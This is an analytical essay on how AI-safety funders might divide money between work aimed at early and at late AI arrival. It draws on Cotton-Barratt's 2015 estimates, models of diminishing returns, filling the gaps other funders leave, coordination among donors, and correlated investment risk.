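A funder who cares only about survival can't trade expected return for lower variance, as the two-outcome argument showed. Diminishing returns don't depend on such a trade, so this reason for splitting still applies to that funder, provided that spending is large enough to use up the best projects. (Tomasik gives another reason, which is that trying several charities shows a donor which ones work.)

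### Cotton-Barratt's estimate in 2015

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on this choice. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at roughly human-level artificial general intelligence arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with work aimed at it arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He left out timelines longer than 70 years because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them, and he described the 20-year cut-off as somewhat arbitrary.

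At the time, almost everyone agreed that later was much more likely. Cotton-Barratt asked whether soon-work might still be the better buy. He assumed logarithmic returns, so that the chance that one more unit of work solves a problem is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the world needs a solution. The value of soon-work relative to later-work is then the product of three ratios:

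- The probability of facing the soon problem divided by the probability of facing the later one.
- How relevant today's work is to the soon problem divided by how relevant it is to the later one. Cotton-Barratt called this factor nearsightedness, because people have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon.
- The total work the later problem will receive divided by the total the soon problem will receive. A high figure favours soon-work, since there is less time for anyone else to do it.

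He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave a probability ratio, with a median of 0.22 and a range from 0.17 to 1.7. Five gave a relevance ratio, from 0.5 to 3 with a median of 1.5, and five gave a ratio of total work, from 1.4 to 30 with a median of 10. Multiplying the medians gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so an extra unit of soon-work was worth about 3.3 times as much as an extra unit of later-work, even though the soon problem was less than a quarter as likely.

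The 3.3 ratio applies only to the next unit of work. Under the equal-marginal-value rule, funders should keep moving money to the soon problem until another unit of work is worth the same on either problem. If returns are logarithmic and work on the later problem stays constant, this happens when total work on the soon problem reaches 3.3 times its current level.

This model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption. Work on each problem grows exponentially, and adding 1% to all the work ever done on a problem keeps the total 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a 1% boost is worth the same whenever AI arrives. What matters now is how much an extra unit adds in percentage terms, and it adds more to the problem with less past work. Five researchers put past work on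 the later problem at 1 to 10 times past work on the soon problem, with a median of 3. The result is

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

which makes later-work about one and a half times as valuable as soon-work.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He tentatively concluded that the field should give more attention to scenarios where AI comes soon, and was more confident that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The estimates don't support a stronger conclusion, since multiplying the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Perhaps no one held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer.

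He also thought the choice might call for a separate effort for each scenario rather than a single strategy for both. By the one-half test, separate efforts are better if general-purpose work does less than half as much good in each scenario as work designed for that scenario.

### How the inputs have changed

The probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. Ord's distribution, described earlier, puts at least 50% probability on the next twenty years, to 2046, and at most 40% on the fifty years after that. The ratio is therefore at least 1.25, compared with the 2015 median of 0.22. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median expert forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2050, which suggests a ratio near 1.

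Other forecasts give much earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, considered a narrower milestone, AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter again by August. Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. This is some reason to give the early dates more weight, although errors over 18 months don't show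 which way a forecast for 2050 is wrong.

If the probability ratio is 1 and the other inputs keep their original medians, Cotton-Barratt's first model gives 15 and his second gives 3, so both now favour soon-work. But the other inputs have changed too.

In 2015, the researchers' median guess was that the later problem would get ten times as much work. The current figure depends on when a large amount of new money arrives. The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $570 million in 2025, less than a third of what they expect to give in 2026, although Coefficient Giving's part of the 2026 figure also covers other catastrophic risks. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, projects that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders will provide $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, with available money jumping in 2028. The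 total for all causes could be far larger. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates, according to the technology news site TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for about $37 billion a year at a 10% payout.

As a rough illustration, suppose AI safety gets $1.85 billion in both 2026 and 2027, and $6.84 billion in every later year. Counting from 2025, the field would have received about 17 times as much money if AI arrives at the end of 2037 as it would if AI arrives at the end of 2027. The ratio falls to about 5 if the two arrival dates are the end of 2039 and the end of 2029. Lack of money is therefore a strong argument for funding work that would be useful before the new donations arrive in 2028, but a much weaker one for funding anything a funder might call "soon" under a 20-year cut-off.

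The estimate of past work is harder to update. In 2015, the median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. A lot of safety research now studies current machine-learning systems, which is more useful if AI arrives early, so the ratio may well have reversed. If soon-work has received twice as much as later-work, the second model gives 0.5 at even odds and favours later-work again.

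### Are returns logarithmic?

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models depend on logarithmic returns, and he warned that a different rate of decline could change their conclusions substantially. Cotton-Barratt had argued for the assumption in 2014. He imagined a research problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D on it, and not at all before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten. He suggested treating D as equally likely to fall in any equal stretch of a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance of success after spending z is then

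log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the solution could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, every doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, which costs a hundred times more. At spending level z, the marginal value of a dollar is therefore proportional to 1/z, which is what η = 1 means.

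Trammell objects that this "simply amounts to assuming the conclusion". Spreading the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale produces logarithmic returns, but spreading it evenly over another scale produces different returns. On an ordinary dollar scale, returns are linear up to the highest plausible cost, and on a square-root scale, η is 0.5. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* concedes much the same about a related model, in which researchers follow the most promising ideas first.

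The objection is right that the scale determines the answer, but Cotton-Barratt did give a reason for choosing the logarithmic one. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of a problem's cost should have a smooth, wide distribution over orders of magnitude, and such a curve is roughly flat over short stretches. This argument works reasonably well for research that nobody knows how to do, but poorly for advising governments or stockpiling protective equipment, where funders have some idea of the costs. Cotton-Barratt's own exceptions include a problem with a slow but reliable solution at a known cost, because the probability is then concentrated around that cost.

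Trammell also objects that research results may not all be equally valuable. Even if the number of solved problems rises with the logarithm of spending, the first method that keeps an AI system under control could be worth far more than the tenth.

Cotton-Barratt also extended the argument from one problem to a whole field. If the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, then solving the easiest first gives roughly logarithmic returns. He also ran a simple simulation of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. When total spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. Over that range, η was therefore about 0.5 with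 100 problems and 0.9 with 200, and the table shows how much that difference matters. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was partly an artefact, because his model runs out of problems, while new ones tend to emerge in real fields.

The historical evidence supports diminishing returns more clearly than logarithmic ones. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals among other evidence. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before rising slightly. But much else about medicine changed over those sixty years, and a falling yield isn't enough to estimate η without also knowing how fast the total spent had grown.

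*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* offers a different basis for a constant η. Suppose the number of opportunities that do more than v units of good per dollar is proportional to v^(-α), so that a few are extremely good and most are mediocre. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, then after spending x, the value per dollar of the next one is proportional to x^(-1/α), so η = 1/α. The share formula can then be used without assuming logarithmic returns, which are the case α = 1. With η at 1 or above, the average opportunity would have infinite value, so logarithmic returns can hold over a range of spending but not at every level.

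The assumption of logarithmic returns also appears outside the 2015 report. Many funders compare causes by multiplying their importance, tractability (how easily extra work makes progress) and neglectedness. This involves no assumption about future returns by itself, but *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that treating importance and tractability as fixed while spending grows implies that progress follows the logarithm of total spending. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* opens with an imagined conversation about two causes. Cause A is 300 times larger than cause B but may be 100 times less tractable, so one speaker concludes that B should get about a third as much money as A. With η = 0.5, the same figures would give B a ninth as much.

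There are few published estimates of η, and none is for AI safety. Trammell reports a 2021 estimate of 0.375, from Berger and Favaloro, for the kind of global health work recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He thinks it is probably too low for deciding how to invest an endowment, because it doesn't account for other donors and the poor themselves having less money when markets fall. But a funder splitting a budget needs to know how fast the value of its spending falls with everything else held constant, which the 0.375 does measure. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be worth only about 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, which implies a lower η of 0.10 to 0.17 if η is constant.

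The answer also depends on how broadly the funder defines each kind of work. Trammell shows that returns diminish more slowly for someone who can move between causes than for someone confined to one of them, and in one of his examples η falls by half. "Early-AI work" covers many separate projects, so its η should be lower than that of any single research programme within it. But Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* points out that a second million dollars looks much less useful than the first if the donor has to spend it immediately, before thinking of a second good project. Early-AI work has to happen quickly, so its returns may fall faster than those of late-AI work. In that case no single η fits both, and the late-AI share should rise as the total budget grows.

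### A model in which curvature rises with spending

Trammell's own example shows that η needn't be constant even for a funder who cares only about survival. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is b with no spending, and each unit of spending multiplies the remaining risk by p, a number below 1. After spending x, the chance of survival is

1 - b·p^x

Each unit of spending would remove the same fraction of the remaining risk if it paid for one more safeguard, all the safeguards were equally likely to fail, they failed independently, and a catastrophe required all of them to fail. If the initial risk b is 20% and each $1 billion removes a tenth of the remaining risk (p = 0.9), the first billion cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, and the tenth cuts it by less than 0.8 percentage points.

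The curvature in this model, η, is -x·log(p). The essay prints -x/log(p), but differentiating the survival formula gives a product. Because p is below 1, log(p) is negative, so η rises linearly from zero as spending x increases. In the example, η is about 0.1 after $1 billion, 1 after $9.5 billion and 2 after $19 billion. Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1, so they describe this model only at about $9.5 billion.

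Applying the equal-marginal-value rule to this model gives a different kind of split. Suppose b and p are the same in both worlds, and each kind of work reduces risk only in its own. Setting q₁p^(x₁) equal to q₂p^(x₂) gives

x₁ - x₂ = log(q₁/q₂) / (-log p)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the budget. At 70/30 odds and p = 0.9 per billion, early-AI work should get the first $8 billion or so, and each kind of work should get half of the rest.

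| Total spending | Early-AI work | Late-AI work |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 100% | 0% |
| $10 billion | 90% | 10% |
| $20 billion | 70% | 30% |
| $40 billion | 60% | 40% |

The odds are the same in every row, but the right split ranges from spending everything on one option to dividing the budget fairly evenly. Real safeguards probably don't fail independently, and people would build the strongest ones first, which would make returns fall faster at the start.

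The amount of money it takes to reduce the risk matters as much as the odds of each world. Donors gave or planned to give about $2.4 billion to AI safety over 2025 and 2026. If it takes $1 billion to remove a tenth of the remaining risk, the whole sum should have gone to work aimed at the more likely world. If it takes $100 million, the best split would have been about 67% for the more likely world and 33% for the other.

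## How a funder's share of total spending changes its best allocation

The best splits worked out so far are for the combined spending of all funders. A single funder controls only part of that money, and the smaller its share, the stronger the case for putting everything into one kind of work.

### The case for giving to one thing

In the magazine column *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) imagined a donor who plans to give first to CARE, an aid agency, and then to the American Cancer Society. Hardly anyone who learned that a stranger was also giving to CARE would decide that CARE now had enough and give to the cancer charity instead. But the stranger's money does as much for CARE as the donor's does. If the stranger's gift doesn't make the cancer charity the better choice, the donor's own first gift doesn't either, so the second gift should also go to CARE.

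This argument needs three premises. The donor cares how well things go in total, no matter who paid. The gift is too small to change which use of money is best. And the donor's estimate of how much good each charity does already accounts for uncertainty, so the donor has a single best guess to act on. If all three are true, the best use of the first dollar is also the best use of the last. On the second premise, Econlib (2008) argues that only someone extremely rich and extremely generous could turn the world's most important cause into its second most important.

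Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, reaches the same conclusion for simple cases but relies on a further claim about risk. He argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when a gamble affects others. He thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical donors.

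A small donor who rejects Snowden's claim about risk should usually still pick one charity. In an example from *On not diversifying charity*, Charity A has $10 million and saves one life per $1,000, while Charity B has $5 million and saves 0.9 lives for the same amount. Either could be a fraud. For a donor with $100 who cares about people dying, the relevant risk is that too much of the combined $15 million depends on one charity being honest. If too much depends on A, the donor would like to move perhaps a million dollars to B, and the best they can do is give B all $100. Otherwise, they should give it all to A. Splitting the $100 as a precaution makes sense only if the existing totals are within $100 of the ideal.

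### Why a small gift's own risk hardly matters

Let V be the total value of the world without the gift, and let U(V) be how highly the funder rates that total. A gift of size b adds bΔ to the total. Both V and Δ are uncertain. For a small gift,

change in expected utility ≈ b·E[U'(V)Δ] + (b²/2)·E[U''(V)Δ²]

U' is the value of one more unit, and U'' is the rate at which that value changes as the total rises. For a risk-averse funder, U'' is negative. Halving the gift halves the term in b but quarters the term in b². The variance of the gift's own effect is b²Var(Δ), so it affects only the b² term, which shrinks faster than the b term as the gift gets smaller.

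Suppose the total before a gift is 1,000 units, η is 1, and the gift is equally likely to do twice as much good as expected or none at all. If the gift adds 1 unit on average, the funder would accept a guaranteed 0.9995 units instead, so the risk reduces the gift's value by 0.05%, which a small funder can ignore. If it adds 100 units on average, the funder would accept 95.4, a reduction of nearly 5%. If it adds 500 units on average, a third of the expected total, the reduction is 17%, which is a serious loss for the funder.

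The term in b has two parts:

E[U'(V)Δ] = E[U'(V)]·E[Δ] + Cov(U'(V), Δ)

A risk-neutral funder would consider only E[Δ], the gift's expected effect. For a risk-averse funder, the covariance still matters however small the gift is, because it is multiplied by b, not b². So a small, risk-averse funder can ignore how widely a gift's results vary, but not whether the gift does most of its good when everything else is going badly.

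The approximation assumes that a small gift makes a small difference whatever happens, but money spent on preventing extinction will almost certainly make no difference and has a minute chance of preventing it. If each dollar raises the probability of survival by the same tiny amount, the gift's expected value is still proportional to b, so the small-funder argument still holds. The variance of the gift's own effect is now proportional to b as well, but the two-outcome argument showed that this doesn't matter to a funder who cares only about survival. *On not diversifying charity* covers both cases by treating a small chance of a large change as a small change.

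### Risks spread across taxpayers

In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used similar mathematics to argue that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate public investments. Their explanation, quoted in Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979), is that the government spreads each investment's risk so widely that nobody bears much of it, so it doesn't have to own many investments whose risks cancel out.

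Suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $10 million and a million taxpayers share it equally. Each then faces a standard deviation of $10. If each has $100,000 and an η of 2, each would pay about a tenth of a cent to avoid this risk, so the total cost is about $1,000. With ten million taxpayers, the cost per person falls by a factor of 100 and the total falls to about $100.

In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees gave a shorter proof and argued that the result applies only in very restricted circumstances. One condition is that the project's returns are independent of people's other income, which is unrealistic for infrastructure because it tends to do well when the whole economy does. Taxes can also link returns and incomes that were initially independent. *Welfare cost of ignoring the beta* points out that Arrow and Lind had written that their results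 depend on returns being independent of the rest of national income. Without independence, the covariance term remains, just as it does for a small gift.

Another condition is that each person's share of the returns shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Foldes and Rees note that this fails for public goods, because everyone receives the full benefit. Preventing a global catastrophe is a public good, so a foundation can't dismiss its risks just because eight billion people share them. An engineered pandemic is just as dangerous to each person when it threatens everyone else too. The small-funder argument avoids this problem. It requires the gift to have little influence on the world's total, but it still holds if each person's life depends on that total.

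### Filling the gap that others leave

Suppose the early-AI world has a 70% chance. With logarithmic returns and equal conditional impact, the world's total portfolio should then be 70% early-AI work and 30% late-AI work. Other funders spend $990 million but split it 80/20, so early-AI work gets $792 million and late-AI work gets $198 million. A funder with $10 million should give all of it to late-AI work, because that raises the late-AI total to only $208 million, still far below the ideal of $300 million.

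Now suppose other funders spend only $400 million, again split 80/20, so that $320 million goes to early-AI work and $80 million to late-AI work. A large funder has another $600 million. It should give $380 million to early-AI work and $220 million to late-AI work, which brings the totals to the ideal $700 million and $300 million. Unlike the small funder, the large funder should split its money, even though the two agree about the odds and the ideal allocation.

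Neither funder should divide its own budget 70/30. In the first case, the next dollar spent on late-AI work does about 1.7 times as much expected good as the next dollar spent on early-AI work. If the small funder gave $7 million to early-AI work and $3 million to late-AI work, it would do about 28% less expected good than if it gave all $10 million to late-AI work.

The point at which a funder should start to split depends on how far the others are from the ideal. Let t be the ideal share for late-AI work and s the smaller share that other funders devote to it. A funder should give only to late-AI work if its share of all spending, including its own, is no more than

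(t - s) / (1 - s)

In the example, the threshold is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. It falls to 6.7% if the others split their money 75/25. If they already split it 70/30, the threshold is zero, and a small funder's choice between the two kinds of work hardly matters because both are equally good at the margin.

The small funder's decision can reverse if it changes its estimate of the ideal split. If it decides that 85/15 is right, it should move its whole $10 million to early-AI work. The $600 million funder would move only a quarter of its budget, ending with $530 million for early-AI work and $70 million for late-AI work. Little evidence exists to settle such estimates. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that catastrophes are too rare to learn from, and that when one doesn't happen, funders can't easily tell whether their grants were the reason.

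In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt recommended much the same procedure to both donors and people deciding what to work on. He suggested that the community discuss the ideal portfolio, and that each person then ask how the community is deviating from it and how they could help correct that. He warned against simply choosing the scenario with the highest product of probability and conditional impact, because conditional impact changes as other people take the best opportunities.

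He also told people to consider their comparative advantage. If Harry, Ron and Hermione each have to do one of three tasks, Hermione can't do them all, even if she is the best at each. The same applies to funders. In the first example, a funder that knows the best early-AI researchers personally might do twice as much good there as other funders could. That would outweigh the 1.7-fold advantage of late-AI work, so this funder should support those researchers.

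Filling one gap can also make another worse. Cotton-Barratt's example is a campaign announcing that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If it takes 25 years instead, people will remember the false alarm and pay less attention when it matters.

### Which funders are large

If only donations count, Coefficient Giving's share is well above all of these thresholds. In 2025 it gave $351 million for AI safety, about 62% of the $570 million from the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its planned $1 billion for 2026 is about 56% of that year's estimated total, while Manifund's $6 million is about 0.3%. The field has depended on one funder for years. Campos and Schiff describe Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, as the main grant-maker for extreme AI risk, with a total of $330 million in grants by 2023.

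Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, and counting their spending changes more than the percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that they spend another $1 billion in 2026, all on early-AI work, and that donors other than Coefficient Giving spend $800 million split 80/20. The ideal split is still 70/30.

| Government and company spending counted | Coefficient Giving's share of the total | Its best gift to early-AI work | Its best gift to late-AI work |
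|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | $620 million | $380 million |
| Half | 43% | $470 million | $530 million |
| All | 36% | $320 million | $680 million |

Counting half of companies' safety spending would be right if a dollar of it reduced catastrophic risk half as much as a donated dollar. Some of what companies call safety work mainly makes their products more reliable, so counting all of it would probably be too much. But if a company would pay for certain research anyway, a foundation that ignores the company's spending will fund too much of the same research.

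In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's grants of more than $150 million so far in 2026 would be about 75% of donations if other donors gave $50 million. If governments spent a further $1 billion on equivalent work, its share would fall to 12.5%. (Both of the added amounts are invented, to show how much depends on them.)

Nuclear security is an even more extreme case, because governments own the weapons and pay to guard them. If a foundation gives $10 million of the $40 million donated to a field, it supplies a quarter of the donations, but only about 0.25% of total spending if governments spend $4 billion on the same goals. For some grants, the larger share is still the relevant one. For example, governments have little reason to pay independent analysts to criticise their nuclear policies, so a foundation that funds such analysts may use up the best opportunities quickly.

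### When other funders respond

So far the other funders' spending has been fixed. In practice, a large funder may change its plans when it sees what smaller ones have done. Suppose a new donor gives $10 million to late-AI work before the $600 million funder decides. The total budget is now $1,010 million, so the large funder, still aiming for 70/30, gives $387 million to early-AI work and $213 million to late-AI work. If the new donor had chosen early-AI work, the large funder would have given $377 million to early-AI work and $223 million to late-AI work. In both cases, early-AI work receives $707 million in total and late-AI work receives $303 million.

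The new donor's choice has not changed the split. That is harmless if the two agree on the ideal split, but if the new donor thinks it should be 50/50, the large funder will undo that correction too. The donor would probably do better to look for good projects that the large funder doesn't know about or can't support. A grant too small for a large foundation to notice is also less likely to change what the foundation does.

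Campos and Schiff describe a dispute that depends on how other funders respond. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and critics say this helped OpenAI speed up AI progress, making the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised the money slightly earlier or from someone else. On that view, the grant did little to speed up AI but may have given Open Philanthropy more say over OpenAI's approach to safety. The defenders' argument also applies to grants that everyone agrees are good. If another funder would have paid for a safety project anyway, the first funder's real contribution is whatever the other funder does with the money it saved.

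### When many small donors make the same correction

A small donor can belong to a large group of donors who reason the same way. In the earlier example, $990 million is split 80/20 between early-AI and late-AI work. If twenty funders with $10 million each look at that split at the same time, each sees a shortage of late-AI work and gives everything to it. Late-AI work then receives $398 million out of $1,190 million, or 33%, which is above the ideal 30%. Together, the funders should have given about $159 million to late-AI work and $41 million to early-AI work.

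The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* gives this as a reason for donors to coordinate. If they decide one after another and can see the latest totals, the problem disappears, because the last few will see that late-AI work has enough money. If they have to decide at the same time, each could give $8 million to late-AI work and $2 million to early-AI work. Each could instead give everything to late-AI work with a probability of 80%, and everything to early-AI work otherwise. The totals would be the same on average, but each would typically differ from its average by about $18 million.

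*Diversity In Giving* considers both solutions and notes that splitting donations makes them more expensive to process, especially small ones. It suggests giving to an organisation that can reallocate the money, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to a charity like Oxfam that is large enough to divide the money among many of its own projects. The organisation then has to solve the large funder's problem, but it can see all the donations at once.

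Donors may also disagree enough that the problem never arises. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), Ozy argues that most people should give to one charity, but that the best charity differs from person to person, so the community will still support many. Scott replies that the case for diversifying confuses a wish to avoid disaster with the fact that good opportunities run out. The twenty funders are a case of opportunities running out, and they would overshoot even if all of them were risk-neutral.

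*On not diversifying charity* argues that correlated decisions are unlikely to matter much in practice, except where many donors follow the same published recommendation without checking whether the charity can use more money. That exception could be important for AI safety, because a few forecasts and grant-makers influence many of the donors. If a widely read forecast changes everyone's timelines at once, donors who each think of themselves as small may all switch to funding the same kind of work.

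### Small fields and projects with a minimum size

A $10 million funder is small next to a $1 billion field but large next to most of the organisations in it. So even if it gives everything to late-AI work, it should move on to another organisation in that area once it has used up the best opportunity. *On not diversifying charity* guesses that splitting between charities is rarely worthwhile until a donor supplies more than a third of one charity's donations. With logarithmic returns, supplying a third of a charity's budget lowers the value of the next dollar to that charity by a third, which is enough to make many good alternatives better.

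A donor that supplies much of an organisation's budget also has a reason to take less financial risk with its own wealth. Tomasik notes that a start-up with only a few possible funders needs stable support, since it can't expand quickly after a windfall and may not survive a shortfall. With many possible funders, at least a few will probably have money to give, so each can take more risk.

Small donations can still be worthwhile when projects come in fixed sizes. Suppose a charity can buy mosquito nets only in crates costing $1,000. A $100 gift usually changes nothing, but if nobody knows how close the charity is to affording its next crate, the gift has about a 10% chance of allowing it to buy a whole one. On average, the gift does as much good as if the charity could buy nets singly.

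This reasoning fails when donors know they are far from the threshold. If a research institute needs $5 million to open and has raised nothing, a funder with $1 million achieves nothing by giving to it alone. The funder needs partners who will commit the other $4 million, or a different project. A small funder may therefore be unable to fill the largest gap in the world's total portfolio, even if it has identified it correctly.

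### Wanting to have made a difference

The $10 million funder that gives everything to late-AI work has a 70% chance of paying for work that the world never needs. Many people would find that hard to accept. If they funded both kinds, they could at least be sure that some of their grants were useful.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines this preference. In one example, Mustafa has $1,000 and two charities to choose from, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. He thinks one is slightly better in expectation, but splitting the money could cut his chance of achieving nothing to about 25%. That appeals to him only if he is averse to risk in the difference he personally makes, not just in how well the world goes.

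To show the conflict, they describe a coin toss that will leave the world with a value of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better for the world, because it offers the same even chance of 10 and a slightly higher value in place of A's 20. But someone who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose A. If that person values their contribution by its square root, they choose A even when B adds up to 40 on tails. (The paper gives a limit of 22.5, but its own figures imply 40.)

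A funder's preference for being sure of having helped can also make a group do worse for certain. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects have opposite outcomes, so if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds and saves four lives. If each man wants to be sure of having helped, both choose the safe projects, which also save four lives in total but do some harm. Funders of early-AI and late-AI work are in a similar position when each kind of work helps only if AI arrives when that work assumes. If each funder buys less effective general-purpose work so that its own grants are sure to help, the world can end up worse off in both futures than if the funders had specialised.

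Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, has similar effects. Greaves and colleagues describe Catalina, who can improve national policy after an election only if she has befriended the winning party beforehand. If she dislikes ambiguity about how much she contributes, she should befriend both parties, so that her contribution doesn't depend on who wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about how well the country does, she should concentrate on whichever party would otherwise govern worse.

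Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference isn't pure benevolence when it leads to choices like these, though they don't claim it is always wrong, since it may help make a person's life meaningful. The desire to make a difference is common. In an experiment by Clair Null, 200 donors divided money among international development charities with similar missions. Most gave to several, even when some offered higher matching rates, and so gave up matching funds equal to 25% of their gifts. About two-thirds of those who split their gifts did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, and the rest seemed averse to risk in how much good their gifts would do.

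A funder can have a practical reason to accept some of this loss. The EA Forum entry points out that even risk-neutral donors can become demoralised if their gifts achieve much less than they expected. A foundation whose staff would leave after ten years of work on a scenario that never happened might reasonably spend some of its budget on the other scenario. But it should weigh the benefit against the loss, which in the $10 million example was 28% of the good the money could have done.

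## Correlated projects and correlated funders

A small funder can ignore the risk that its own gift achieves little, because the gift barely changes the total achieved worldwide. That doesn't justify being risk-neutral about everything, mainly because being small doesn't help if everyone's results rise and fall together.

Paul Christiano raised this objection in 2013, while working out how donors should invest money they plan to give away later. People tend to give in proportion to their incomes, so if markets do 10% better, a cause can expect about 10% more from all its donors, and each extra dollar will do less good. Before considering this effect, he thought that a donor who supplies a tiny part of a cause's budget should simply seek the highest expected return, since twice the money would do about twice the good.

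This changes the small donor's choice only if the donor's own investments follow the market. Christiano argued that they usually do. If two investors' holdings have equal expected returns but don't move together perfectly, both can reduce their risk by swapping half of what they own. After enough trades like that, most people hold a bit of everything, so when one donor loses 10% in a bad year, other donors have usually lost about 10% too.

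### One manager in a thousand

Trammell makes the same point with a billionaire whose $1 billion would ideally be 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. The billionaire gives 1,000 managers $1 million each. If 999 of them choose the 60/40 mix, the last one should choose it too. She would be wrong to put it all in shares on the grounds that $1 million is too small to matter.

Her mistake alone would cost the billionaire almost nothing, though. Trammell's essay roughly assumes that shares return 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 14%, and that bonds return 1%. On those figures, 60% in shares is ideal if η is about 4.25. If only the last manager put everything in shares, the billionaire would lose the equivalent of about $7 a year. If all 1,000 did, the loss would be about $6.7 million a year, because the cost grows with the square of the deviation from the ideal mix. This kind of reasoning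 is therefore harmful mainly when many small funders follow it.

Copying other donors' investments makes sense only if those donors are investing well. Trammell's general advice is to fill the gap that others leave, as with grants, by investing so that the donors' combined holdings come closer to the ideal. On this view, a donor who thinks the others are too cautious should take a lot of risk. Christiano still favoured risky investments, because he thought that the returns to most altruistic spending diminish no faster than logarithmically and that other altruists probably invest too cautiously. Trammell found little evidence that returns diminish so slowly, and guessed that philanthropists should take only slightly more risk than individuals do.

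### The risk a small funder can ignore

A small funder can still ignore project-specific risk, but not common risk. Suppose value is logarithmic in the total wealth of a cause's donors. Suppose also that an investment is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%, for an average gain of 5%. If the result depends on a coin toss that affects nobody else, a donor with $1 million among much richer donors should stake all of it, because the average gain is $50,000 and a dollar does about the same good whichever way the coin lands.

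Now suppose every other donor holds the same investment. If it gains, all the donors are 50% richer and a dollar does two-thirds as much good as before, so the small donor's gain of $500,000 is worth about $333,000 at the original value of a dollar. If it loses, a dollar does 1.67 times as much good as before, so the loss of $400,000 is equivalent to losing about $667,000. The small donor faces the same odds as before, but on average the gamble does as much harm as throwing away $167,000.

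Trammell thinks start-ups are the most important private gambles open to small philanthropists. A small philanthropist needn't worry much about the risk that a start-up fails for reasons specific to that company, but start-ups also tend to boom and crash with the stock market. Trammell suggests that if some of a cause's donors start companies, the others should invest more cautiously to balance them.

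According to *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, governments have made a similar mistake by using the theorem to ignore risk even in public projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

### How closely funders' fortunes move together

Trammell's argument prompted several replies about the strength of the correlation. Someone who had worked on these questions at Open Philanthropy doubted that it matters much for global poverty, because poor people in rural Africa depend heavily on government spending, foreign aid and their own farms, none of which follows the stock market closely from year to year. The link may be stronger over decades. But a foundation that earns 7% a year and spends at the same rate will have spent about three-quarters of its present assets within 20 years, so a correlation that appears only over decades should affect only how it invests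 the remaining quarter.

Another commenter argued that share prices have little to do with the opportunities open to donors, since natural disasters, for example, happen whether or not the market has crashed. Trammell acknowledged that he had heard of two analyses that found no correlation, or even a negative one, between share prices and national output. He replied that if share funds lost 10% a year for the next 30 years, he would expect the world economy to be smaller than it is today, and he offered to bet on it. His reply is persuasive about extreme cases, but it doesn't show that the correlation is strong in ordinary years.

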